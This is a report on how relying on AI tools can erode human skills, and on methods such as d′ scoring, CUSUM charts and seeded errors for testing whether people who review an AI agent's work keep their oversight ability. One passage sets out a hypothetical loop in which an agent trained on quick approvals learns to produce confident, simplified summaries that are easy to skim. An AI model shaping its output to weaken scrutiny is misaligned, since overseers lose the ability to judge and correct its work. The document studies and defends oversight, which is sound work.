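*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

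| Patients with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three found growths more often and three less often. But the study doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The experienced group's results are consistent with a fall in detection rate from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, including one who performed only 14.

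The two studies also tested different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may end once doctors stop using the tool. Their study may also have missed a short-lived loss in its last phase. Each doctor was supposed to do at least 100 examinations without help, which is a lot of practice, and a poor first week would barely change the average for the whole phase.

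A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without the AI tool, while the others didn't change significantly. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers suggest that the tool may have taught the better doctors something they could use without it. But the study had no group that never used the tool, and the doctors could have improved over three years for other reasons.

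That reply answered a letter from Henry and East (2026), *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, which questions whether the adenoma detection rate still measures the right skill. In the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients examined without the tool and in 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. Henry and East suspect that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers respond that the cancers were few and large enough to see without the tool, so the patients in the two groups probably differed.

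The dispute affects any study of lost skill that relies on this rate, whoever is right about the cancers. A doctor's rate can rise because she finds more tiny growths, even if she gets no better at finding dangerous ones. It could also fall because she finds fewer tiny growths, without much harm to patients.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after using AI, the Polish one. Given the conflicting studies since then, it is reasonable to treat the fall in Poland as a warning that others should try to confirm, but not as an estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

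### Learning with an AI system

The colonoscopists were experts when the tool arrived, but Bainbridge's worry about the next generation concerns people who learn a task with automation from the start. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomised experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers use a software library that was new to them, and half could ask an AI assistant for help. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the programmers who had been given the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and the rest averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill they would need to supervise a coding agent.

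People who used the assistant to understand the library, by asking for explanations or asking conceptual questions, tended to score well, while those who just had it write the code tended to score badly. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Because the experiment had a control group, it is better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of doctors and pilots. But it concerns skills that people fail to acquire and, as Gan and Gan note, provides no evidence of how fast existing skills deteriorate. Participants also took the quiz right after a single session. A programmer who used the library every day for a month might catch up, with or without an assistant.

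### Repeated surveys and self-reports

For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. The proportion who used AI every day rose from 52.4 to 95.7 per cent. Accuracy on the mathematical test problems fell from 95.2 per cent on the simplest to 47.8 per cent on the most complex. On the most complex problem, participants' belief that they had the right answer exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

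Hümmer and colleagues conclude that checking solutions has replaced producing them as the main difficulty. They describe their study as exploratory, and it can't establish whether anyone lost skill. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people dropped out between surveys and others joined, so changes over time may partly reflect who answered. The study had no comparison group and no significance tests. The fall in accuracy is from easier to harder problems, not over the six months. Even that comparison may involve different people, because the first three accuracy figures fit a group of 21 and the last fits a group of 23.

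*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work about their thinking, and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People with more confidence in the AI system reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Many also said they spent less effort on gathering information and carrying out the task, and more on verifying the system's answers and fitting them into their own work.

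The survey measured how much effort people said they put into particular tasks, so it doesn't show whether they could still do those tasks alone. Someone who uses a calculator thinks less about long division but may still know how to do it. Critical thinking is also hard to report accurately, since people who failed to question an answer may not realise there was anything to question. The link with confidence could run either way, because examining the system's answers closely may lower people's confidence in it.

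### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues draw a sweeping conclusion from research of this kind, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who rely on AI agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other points of view and doubt what they read. The abilities that oversight requires then fade, and newcomers may never develop them.

They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves an agent's plans quickly. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. She might then examine its work even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it remains one. Such training would make oversight worse even if the overseer lost no skill, because the agent's summaries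 and plans would be harder to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that such effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to read, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust, and cite people who report difficulty concentrating and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. The difference between agents and search engines is a good reason to expect oversight to be harder, but it isn't evidence that overseers lose skill. The people in the essay study weren't overseeing an agent.

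A more serious objection is that the research covers tasks, such as finding growths on a screen and flying a simulator, that are much narrower than deciding what a health service should do about missed appointments. Much of the research also lacks controls. The Polish study had no centres that carried on without the tool, and Casner and colleagues had no earlier results for their pilots. The experiment with the strongest design measured learning rather than the loss of existing skill. None of these studies tested how well people frame a problem, or decide when to abandon one, before and after a long period of working with an agent.

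The objection doesn't show that framing and meta-level control are safe from decay. Research on skill decay gives some reason to worry about them, because both are cognitive skills that most people rarely practise. But the manager may keep up her skill at framing through work that doesn't involve the agent, such as talking to patients and receptionists.

Mitchell and colleagues also overstate their case by blaming oversight itself. Bainbridge blamed the loss of practice, and oversight can be a form of practice. A reviewer who looks for real faults every day and finds out which ones she missed may well get better at finding them. The Norwegian doctors didn't measurably lose skill, and the better Japanese doctors improved. Their claim is more plausible for an overseer who approves work without examining it, never learns whether she was right, and no longer does any of the work herself. After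 a year of that, the clinics' manager would have had very little practice at judging work.

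## Testing for loss of supervisory skill over time

To find out whether supervisors are losing their skill, an organisation has to test the same people more than once, on work whose faults are already known. Suppose ten of the clinics' staff review the agent's booking changes, such as moving a patient to another clinic. They query changes that look wrong and let the rest through. An automated checker helps them by marking suspicious changes.

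### Hits, false alarms and d′

A hit is a query about a faulty change, and a false alarm is a query about a sound one. The hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because a reviewer who queried every change would catch every fault. Sensitivity takes both rates into account:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* gives the point on the standard bell curve with a given percentage of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 0.84 for 80 per cent and about −1.28 for 10 per cent. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of faults and queries 10 per cent of sound changes therefore has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. A reviewer who queries faulty and sound changes equally often has a d′ of 0.

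The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every change looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Faulty changes look worse on average, but some sound ones look worse than some faulty ones. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The reviewer queries anything that looks worse than some threshold. If she moves the threshold, her hits and false alarms both change but d′ doesn't.

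Suppose the reviewers' hit rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent in the year after the agent is introduced. Whether this shows a loss of skill depends on how their false alarm rate changed over the same period.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| A year later, if false alarms hold steady | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
| A year later, if false alarms fall too | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 |

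The reviewers now miss 30 in every 100 faulty changes instead of 20. If false alarms hold steady, the reviewers have become worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones. If they fall to 5.5 per cent, the reviewers can tell the two apart as well as before but have become more reluctant to object. Patients are equally exposed to faults in both cases.

That conclusion assumes that impressions of faulty and sound work are equally spread out. A tester can check this by asking reviewers how confident they are, as *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) did with about 800 volunteers who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Their answers ran from −3 (certain the people were different) to 3 (certain they were the same). A tester can use such ratings to calculate d′ at several thresholds. If d′ changes a lot between thresholds, the assumption is wrong and she needs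 a different formula.

### How much can one test show?

If each reviewer judges 100 faulty and 100 sound changes in each test, the fall in d′ from 2.12 to 1.81 has a standard error of about 0.31, as large as the fall itself. A reviewer whose skill hadn't changed would have roughly a one-in-six chance of showing a fall at least that big, so one person's result is weak evidence of lost skill.

Averaging the results of ten reviewers cuts the standard error to about 0.10, so a fall of 0.31 is unlikely to be due to chance. But this works only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If the second set of cases is harder, all ten will do worse together. Even a correlation of 0.2 between their errors raises the standard error of the average to about 0.16. The tester can guard against a difference in difficulty by making two sets of cases and having half the reviewers start with one set and half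 with the other.

Extra sound cases also improve precision, and they take less work to prepare because nobody has to plant errors in them. With 400 sound cases instead of 100, the standard error for one reviewer falls from 0.31 to about 0.23.

### A testing protocol

Most of the following steps come from Gan and Gan, who offer them as proposals and not as a validated standard.

1. **Name the class of error.** The health service might choose changes that make a patient wait longer than the doctor's referral allows. A good score on these says little about whether reviewers would notice a patient sent to the wrong specialist.
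2. **Take a baseline before the agent arrives.** Without one, a low score two years later could mean that reviewers have lost the skill or that they never had it.
3. **Prepare new cases with known answers.** Someone independent has to establish which changes are faulty. If real faults are too rare, the tester can seed them, for example by taking a change that she has verified and moving the date past the deadline. She also needs sound changes, or she can't calculate a false-alarm rate.
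4. **Test each reviewer with and without the checker.** The reviewer should see different cases each time, so that she can't remember the answers, and the order should vary between reviewers. The unaided test should include the sort of work that would reach her if the checker failed. If it fails because the agent has started doing something new, the cases will be unfamiliar.
5. **Score the checker alone on the same cases.**
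6. **Record each person's practice.** This means how many changes she examined without help, what feedback she got and what training she did. Job titles and attendance lists aren't enough. The US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in 2013, but a government audit three years later found it poorly placed to say how often they did.
7. **Repeat the test at intervals,** with fresh cases of similar difficulty.

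### Are reviewers using the checker well?

An evaluator who tests the reviewers and the checker separately can calculate how well they should do together, because in Gan and Gan's model their d′² values add if their evidence is independent. The figures below are invented.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 4.5 |
| Checker alone | 89% | 10% | 2.51 | 6.3 |
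| Reviewers with the checker, in theory | 98% | 10% | 3.29 | 10.8 |
| Reviewers with the checker, as tested | 93% | 10% | 2.76 | 7.6 |

The checker could have added 6.3 to the reviewers' score but added only 3.1. A manager who saw just the rise from 80 to 93 per cent would probably have been pleased.

The shortfall has several possible causes. The reviewers and the checker may notice the same faults, so their evidence overlaps. Automation bias may lead the reviewers to ignore what they see for themselves. The checker's design may also contribute, because a simple mark gives a reviewer less information than a graded score would. The calculation measures the total shortfall but doesn't separate these causes.

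If the agent begins to make a kind of change that the checker's designers never considered, the checker may miss more faults while still marking bookings as usual. Scoring the checker regularly on current work would also reveal this, as a fall in d′, before anyone noticed a breakdown.

### Estimating how fast skill fades

Gan and Gan call the share of skill that remains from one period to the next the survival rate, *q*. They measure skill as a reviewer's unaided d′² minus what people without special training would score. The next period's skill is then

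*q* × (this period's skill) + (what practice and training added).

Suppose untrained people score 0.25 and the reviewers' d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.81 over a year. Their skill has fallen from 4.26 to 3.01. If they had no practice or training in that time, they retained 71 per cent of it, or about 92 per cent per quarter. But if practice during the year added 0.5, they retained only 2.51 of the original 4.26, or 59 per cent. The same two test results can therefore imply quite different rates of loss, so the protocol includes a record of practice.

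With repeated tests of many people, a regression can estimate the survival rate and the value of practice together. It finds the combination of previous score, practice and training that best predicts the next score.

Luck distorts the estimate. Someone who does unusually well on one test because the cases happened to suit her will tend to do worse on the next, even if her skill hasn't changed, and the regression will count some of this drop as lost skill. Gan and Gan's remedy is to split each test in half and score the halves separately. One half then serves as a statistical instrument for the other, so that only the part of the score common to both halves affects the estimate.

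The method needs a lot of data. In one simulated organisation, reviewers lose 0.37 units of d′² in a period without practice, but a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.8. This test could show that the organisation is far below the level needed to catch 90 per cent of errors, but not that its reviewers are slightly worse than they were last time. To measure the loss, the organisation would have to test more people, use more cases or wait longer between tests.

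A measured decline in skill also doesn't prove that the AI system caused it. In the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, patients and workload changed too. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order, so that at any time some teams have used it for longer than others. Researchers would test everyone without the tool and allow for changes that affected all teams at once. They could also assign extra training at random to see whether it prevents the loss of skill. Nobody has reported the results of such a study.

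### Watching for a slow decline

An annual test may come many months after a decline has begun. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can give an earlier warning because it adds up small shortfalls as they happen. *CUSUM*, a medical paper about early feedback on performance, gives an example with a target of nine successes in ten. Each failure adds 0.9 to the total and each success subtracts 0.1, so the total stays roughly level if a person meets the target and climbs if she falls short.

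*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a more formal version that hospitals use to monitor surgeons. This version compares two possible rates, such as missing 20 per cent of seeded errors and missing 30 per cent. A miss is 1.5 times as likely under the worse rate, and a hit is 0.875 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios give scores of 0.41 for a miss and −0.13 for a hit. The scores are in a ratio of about three to one, so the clinics could add 3 points for a miss and subtract 1 for a hit.

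The total never goes below zero. Otherwise a reviewer who did well for a year could push it so low that a later decline would take months to show. When the total reaches a limit, somebody investigates.

Setting the limit to reduce false alarms also delays detection of a real loss of skill. The table gives averages for this scoring system, assuming the total starts at zero.

| Limit | Seeded errors before an alarm, if she still misses 20% | Seeded errors before an alarm, if she now misses 30% |
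|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 80 | about 27 |
| 15 points | about 230 | about 47 |
| 20 points | about 550 | about 70 |

Suppose each reviewer gets five seeded errors a week and the limit is 15 points. The chart takes about nine weeks to reveal a decline, and a reviewer who hasn't declined sets off a false alarm about once a year. But with ten reviewers, the manager gets a false alarm roughly every five weeks.

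She also has to decide in advance how large a decline to look for. *CGR-CUSUM* warns that the wrong choice can delay detection. In *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, one of two versions of the chart raised no alarm about a surgeon's operating times, while the other raised four for the same surgeon, starting with the 52nd operation.

An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that skill has been lost. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* examined a year in which 27 newborn babies had poor scores on a standard health check, ten more than expected. It advises beginning any investigation by checking that the data are accurate. The clinics' chart counts only misses, so it can't distinguish a loss of skill from a higher threshold. When it raises an alarm, the next step is a full test that includes sound changes.

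Most examples of these charts concern surgery and other procedures, where a failure usually becomes apparent on its own. Doctors have used them on experienced colleagues as well as trainees. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, for example, monitored senior physicians. The arithmetic would be the same for people who review an agent's work, but the failures would have to be seeded errors that the reviewers missed.

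### Seeded errors at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat and immediately learns whether it was projected. If it was, she examines the bag again without the projected image. The clinics would need a similar safeguard to prevent seeded faults from reaching patients.

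*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public analysis of TIP scores, covering 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Reliability here means the extent to which differences between screeners' scores reflect real differences rather than luck. About 100 threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners caught fewer than 90 per cent of the threats on average.

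A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the variation in scores is real. Buser and colleagues consider this adequate for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the result has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 threats, and 0.9 about 390, by the standard formula they use. A reviewer at the clinics who checks 50 changes a day, with seeded errors in 2 per cent of them, would see one seeded error a day and need about five months to reach 100.

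Scores on projected threats also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that performance on seeded errors can reflect performance on real ones. Earlier evidence was mixed. For example, one study found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

The system Buser and colleagues studied recorded only hits and misses, so nobody can calculate d′ from its data. A screener's score could improve because she got better at spotting threats or because she started stopping more bags.

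#### How realistic are the threats?

Some projected threats are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport and considered 34 per cent unrealistic, either because the image looked wrong or because they thought no terrorist would have put a weapon there. Examples included a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe and a gun lying on top of a small purse. The researchers concluded that threat image projection scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

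*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that one kind of flaw in projected threat images had only a small effect. In the study, 83 screeners found threats more easily when the threats lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag. The researchers estimated that without this clue, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7 per cent. That estimate doesn't include the effect of implausible hiding places.

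Seeded errors in office work could have similar flaws. If a tester always moves appointments by exactly 30 days, reviewers may learn to look for that. Her errors may also differ from the agent's, particularly after the agent is updated. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* found that people's ability to spot a false match depended on which face recognition algorithm produced it and on that algorithm's security setting. A health service that keeps the same seeded errors after changing its agent may therefore be testing reviewers on errors they no longer encounter.

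#### Do seeded errors improve performance?

TIP is meant to sharpen screeners' attention as well as measure it. Real bombs are extremely rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find rare ones. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that was present in a tenth of the displays. The researchers added either displays with a planted T or a short block in which half the displays had one, and told the students afterwards where it was. With these additions, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false alarms stayed rare.

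In a second experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. Planting targets helped people find a letter more the more often that letter was planted, and helped little if it was never planted. The stimuli were much simpler than luggage or bookings, but the result suggests that planting late appointments might only make reviewers better at catching late appointments. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that hadn't.

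#### What went wrong in practice

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses TIP to monitor its screeners every month, but the data have gaps. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that almost 14 per cent of airports submitted no TIP results in 2013. Some had switched the system off because it didn't work with their new X-ray machines.

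The agency's covert tests had a different problem. Local staff usually ran them, and screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the same tests at 40 airports. TSA officials suspected that screeners had often known they were being tested. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

According to GAO, TSA decided in 2017 that Threat Image Projection (TIP) was effective at keeping screeners vigilant but of little use for designing their training, because it inserted threats at random. An organisation that wants to learn which skills are fading would therefore need to deliberately choose which errors to seed and record the results for each class of error.

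### Signals from everyday work

Testing takes time, whereas an organisation can collect some figures automatically as people work. But each of these figures has a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate rises | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Reviewers have stopped looking for them |
| Review time falls | Reviewers have become quicker, or the work is simpler | They skim |
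| Override rate falls | The agent's proposals suit the reviewers better | Reviewers defer to the agent |
| Share of overrides that were right falls | The agent no longer makes obvious mistakes, so only doubtful cases remain | Reviewers have become worse at recognising faults |

The changes in approvals and interruptions among people who use coding agents were ambiguous for the same reason.

Review time is a little more informative when recorded alongside what the reviewer did. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked financial drafts, each with one wrong figure planted in it. It caught none of the errors when it couldn't look anything up, 32 per cent with one look-up, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. In a separate experiment, where 30 per cent of the drafts had an error, the model made about seven fewer look-ups per draft when told that only 3 per cent did.

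People may not behave like this model, but if they do, a reviewer who believes the agent is reliable will check less, which is sensible only if she is right. The results also suggest that a drop in effort can matter a lot or hardly at all. Going from nine look-ups to three would let through about half the errors, whereas going from 20 to nine would let through none.

The share of overrides that were right can be especially misleading when it rises. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. A reviewer overrides 60 per 1,000 and is right about 40 of them, or 67 per cent. A year later she overrides only 20 per 1,000 and is right about 19, or 95 per cent. A manager might take this as improvement, but the reviewer now catches 38 per cent of the faults instead of 80. Her d′ fell only from 2.9 to 2.8, so the main change is that she objects only when she is almost certain.

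Nobody could calculate that from the overrides alone, without knowing how many faults she let through. Passive signals are still worth collecting, since a sudden change in one is a good reason to run the next test sooner.

### Testing the other two functions

The methods so far measure only one part of external evaluation, which is finding known kinds of fault. No validated test seems to track how well supervisors frame problems or decide when to stop as they work with AI agents over time, so the three tests below are proposals.

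#### Writing a frame before seeing the AI's

Twice a year, the clinics' manager reads short descriptions of four unfamiliar problems, such as patients complaining that they can't get through by phone. For each one, she writes without AI all six parts of a frame, from the goal to the stopping condition. She then sees an AI system's frame and may revise her own.

Beforehand, a group of receptionists, doctors and patients lists what a good frame should take into account. Judges count how many of these points each of the supervisor's frames covers. They see frames from different years mixed together and undated, so that expecting a decline can't lead them to mark the later ones down. Her first versions measure her unaided skill, and her revisions show whether she uses the AI system's suggestions or simply adopts them.

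The obvious weakness of this test is that problem framing has no answer key. A manager's frame could include an important point that nobody listed, so judges should be able to add points and rescore all the frames. Four problems are also too few to learn much about one manager.

#### Finding a planted fault in a brief

The manager reads 20 briefs for an AI agent, half of which contain a planted fault. For example, a faulty brief might list the booking system's count of missed appointments as acceptable evidence of success. She marks each brief as sound or faulty and explains why. A tester can then calculate d′, a measure of how well she distinguishes faulty briefs from sound ones, though with only 20 briefs its standard error would be about 0.7. The results would be more informative if many managers took the test.

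The health service could have experienced managers check that its planted faults are fair, using the method from *Tampered ML* (2026). *Tampered ML* planted realistic flaws in the designs of published machine-learning experiments to test whether AI models could detect them. Human reviewers first saw the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. In the health service's test itself, each person should see only one version of a brief, because at work they will have no sound version to compare it with.

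#### Stopping or continuing a recorded run

A tester could take 40 runs with known outcomes from an agent's old logs, show the manager the first hour of each, and ask whether she would pay for a second hour. Suppose that success is worth £300 and an hour costs £55, as in the search for the cause of late cancellations, and that ten of the 40 runs succeeded in the second hour.

| Decision | Hours bought | Successes | Net gain |
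|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every run | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Continue every run | 40 | 10 | £800 |
| Continue 16 runs, including eight that succeed | 16 | 8 | £1,520 |
| Continue only those that succeed | 10 | 10 | £2,450 |

A manager who gained £1,520 one year and £900 the next might be getting worse at recognising hopeless runs. The tester should score the whole set of decisions rather than each one, because stopping a run can be the right decision even if the run later succeeds. She could also hide the agent's progress reports in half the runs to see how much they sway the manager.

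The logs don't cover what happened after someone gave up on a run, so the test can use only runs that continued for another hour. Those runs were probably more promising than average.

### Ability and attention

A formal test measures how well a reviewer can find errors when she is trying hard. She knows that somebody is watching and that many of the cases are faulty. During an ordinary week, perhaps one change in 200 is faulty and she has other work to finish. Seeding errors into her ordinary work measures how well she reviews under those conditions, provided she can't tell the seeded errors from real ones.

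Using both an unaided test and faults seeded in daily work helps to identify the problem. If the clinics' reviewers still catch 80 per cent of faults in the test but only 50 per cent of the seeded ones, they have kept the skill but may be tired, bored or relying on the checker. Loss of skill is a more likely explanation if their d′ in the unaided test has also fallen.

The seeded errors have to be rare for this comparison to work. If a tenth of the changes in a reviewer's daily work contain one, she will expect faults and look harder. But the rarer the errors are, the longer it takes to collect enough of them to estimate her hit rate. Pooling results across reviewers gives an estimate sooner, but only for the team as a whole.

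### Practice effects and people who leave

People often do better on a second test because they are used to the format, which can hide a real decline in skill. A practice session before the baseline removes some of this effect. The organisation can also keep a few reviewers out of the early tests. If reviewers first tested after two years do worse than colleagues tested every six months, those colleagues have either learned the format or kept their skills up through repeated testing. In both cases, the regular scores overstate the skill of reviewers who are not tested regularly.

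Staff turnover can also lower the average when no reviewer has got worse. Suppose five of the ten reviewers have a d′ of 2.4 and the other five have 1.8, so the average is 2.1. If three of the better reviewers leave and their replacements score 1.5, the average drops to 1.83, nearly as large a fall as the one from 2.12 to 1.81. Hümmer and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their three surveys.

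The health service should therefore report both the change in scores among reviewers who took both tests and the average score of everyone now in the job. The first shows whether individuals are losing skill, and the second shows how well the clinics would cope if the checker failed. The second figure reflects departures as well as forgetting, since the clinics lose an expert's skill either way.

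## Responding to a measured decline

Suppose the clinics' reviewers caught 80 per cent of faulty booking changes in the unaided test before the clinics began using the agent, and 70 per cent a year later. Before sending them all on a course, the manager has to work out what went wrong, because a course on spotting faults does little for a reviewer who can still spot them but has stopped objecting.

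| What the tests show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer's unaided d′ has fallen since her baseline | Atrophy | Practice without the checker, with feedback |
| A newcomer's unaided d′ is low, and she has never scored higher | She never acquired the skill | Teaching, followed by practice |
| Unaided d′ is steady, but she passes faults when the checker hasn't marked them | Deference to the checker | A procedure in which she judges first |
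| Unaided d′ is steady, but hits and false alarms have both fallen | A higher threshold for objecting | An agreed new threshold |
| Unaided d′ is steady, but she misses more seeded errors late in the day | Fatigue | Shorter sessions or fewer items |

Practice suits someone who once knew how to do the job. A newcomer who doesn't know which referrals have deadlines will repeat her mistakes in practice, so someone has to explain the deadlines and go through examples with her first. If she learns with an AI assistant, she should probably ask it for explanations as well as answers, since the programmers who did this in Shen and Tamkin's experiment tended to learn more.

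If reviewers have only raised their threshold for querying a change, they need neither practice nor teaching. Suppose their false alarms have fallen from 10 to 5.5 per cent along with their hits, so that their d′ is still 2.12. If a missed fault costs the clinics £100 and a query costs £5 of staff time, reviewers should query any change with more than a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. Out of 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, returning to the old threshold would catch five more faults and produce about 43 more needless queries. The extra queries would cost £240 and save £500. The manager should also find out why the threshold rose, because telling reviewers to query more won't achieve much if, for example, they have to write a report for every query.

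### How reactor operators stay in practice

Nuclear power plants have long had to keep people ready for events that almost never happen. *Licenses*, a subpart of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction before resuming their duties. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures.

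Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts no more than two years. Under the standard programme, they practise certain events annually, including losses of coolant and electrical power, and others every two years, such as a fault in an automatic system that controls the nuclear reaction. Much of this can take place on a simulator. An operator enters an accelerated retraining programme if an evaluation clearly shows that she needs it.

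An operator could work all her shifts in an uneventful quarter and get no practice at handling an emergency. The simulated failures and the annual test provide that practice, while the shifts keep her familiar with the plant, which a simulator session once a year would not.

*Training, examination, and proficiency program*, a newer section of the Code of Federal Regulations, has each plant it covers design its own programme for keeping operators proficient, subject to the regulator's approval. It sets no minimum number of shifts. Operators take an examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails must stop work until they have retrained and passed. This lets a plant fit practice to its design, but it depends more heavily on a good examination.

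### Airline pilots and the missing count

*Pilot qualification*, the Code of Federal Regulations' rule on airline pilots' recent experience, is simpler. A pilot must have made three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days, either in the same type of aeroplane or in an approved simulator. If she hasn't, she must make three under the supervision of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing at the lowest limits her airline may use. The check pilot must certify that she is proficient and can ask for more manoeuvres first.

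The rule doesn't specify how much of the flying she must do by hand. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities for manual flight. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, examined the results. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines and concluded that the FAA was "not well positioned to determine" how often pilots flew manually. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90 per cent of flight time, but it hadn't determined whether its advice had led to more manual flying.

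The auditors found a similar gap in pilots' training to supervise the automation. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the call-outs pilots make when they act or notice a change. The audit shows that the FAA lacked the information to tell whether its remedy was working, but it doesn't show that pilots' skills had declined. The FAA has since issued *Flightpath Management* (2022), which covers manual flying but offers only guidance and recommended practices.

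The clinics can avoid this problem cheaply by having their software log every change that a reviewer judges without the checker's help.

### How much practice is enough?

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that reviewers have to catch rather than on a number of hours.

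At the clinics, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of faults and query 10 per cent of sound changes have 4.26 units of skill, measured as d′² above the untrained level. Without practice, they would lose about 1.25 units in a year. If the clinics' records suggest that every 100 unaided reviews with feedback add 0.1 units, each reviewer needs about 1,250 such reviews a year to stay at 80 per cent. That is five of the 50 changes she checks each day. If she has already fallen to 70 per cent, she needs between eight and nine a day to return to 80 per cent in a year.

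She can practise without patients losing the checker's protection. She can record her own judgment, see the checker's mark, and then decide. She gets immediate feedback whenever she and the checker disagree, but learns nothing from a fault they both miss. Seeded errors would help with that, because the tester knows the right answer.

### Why a promise to retrain isn't enough

Training that starts when the checker fails takes time to help, so reviewers must already have enough skill to last until it does. Gan and Gan illustrate this with an organisation that needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. Its existing skill has to last through the period in which the checker fails and the three that follow.

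| Periods since the failure | Skill, starting from 1 | Skill, starting from 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

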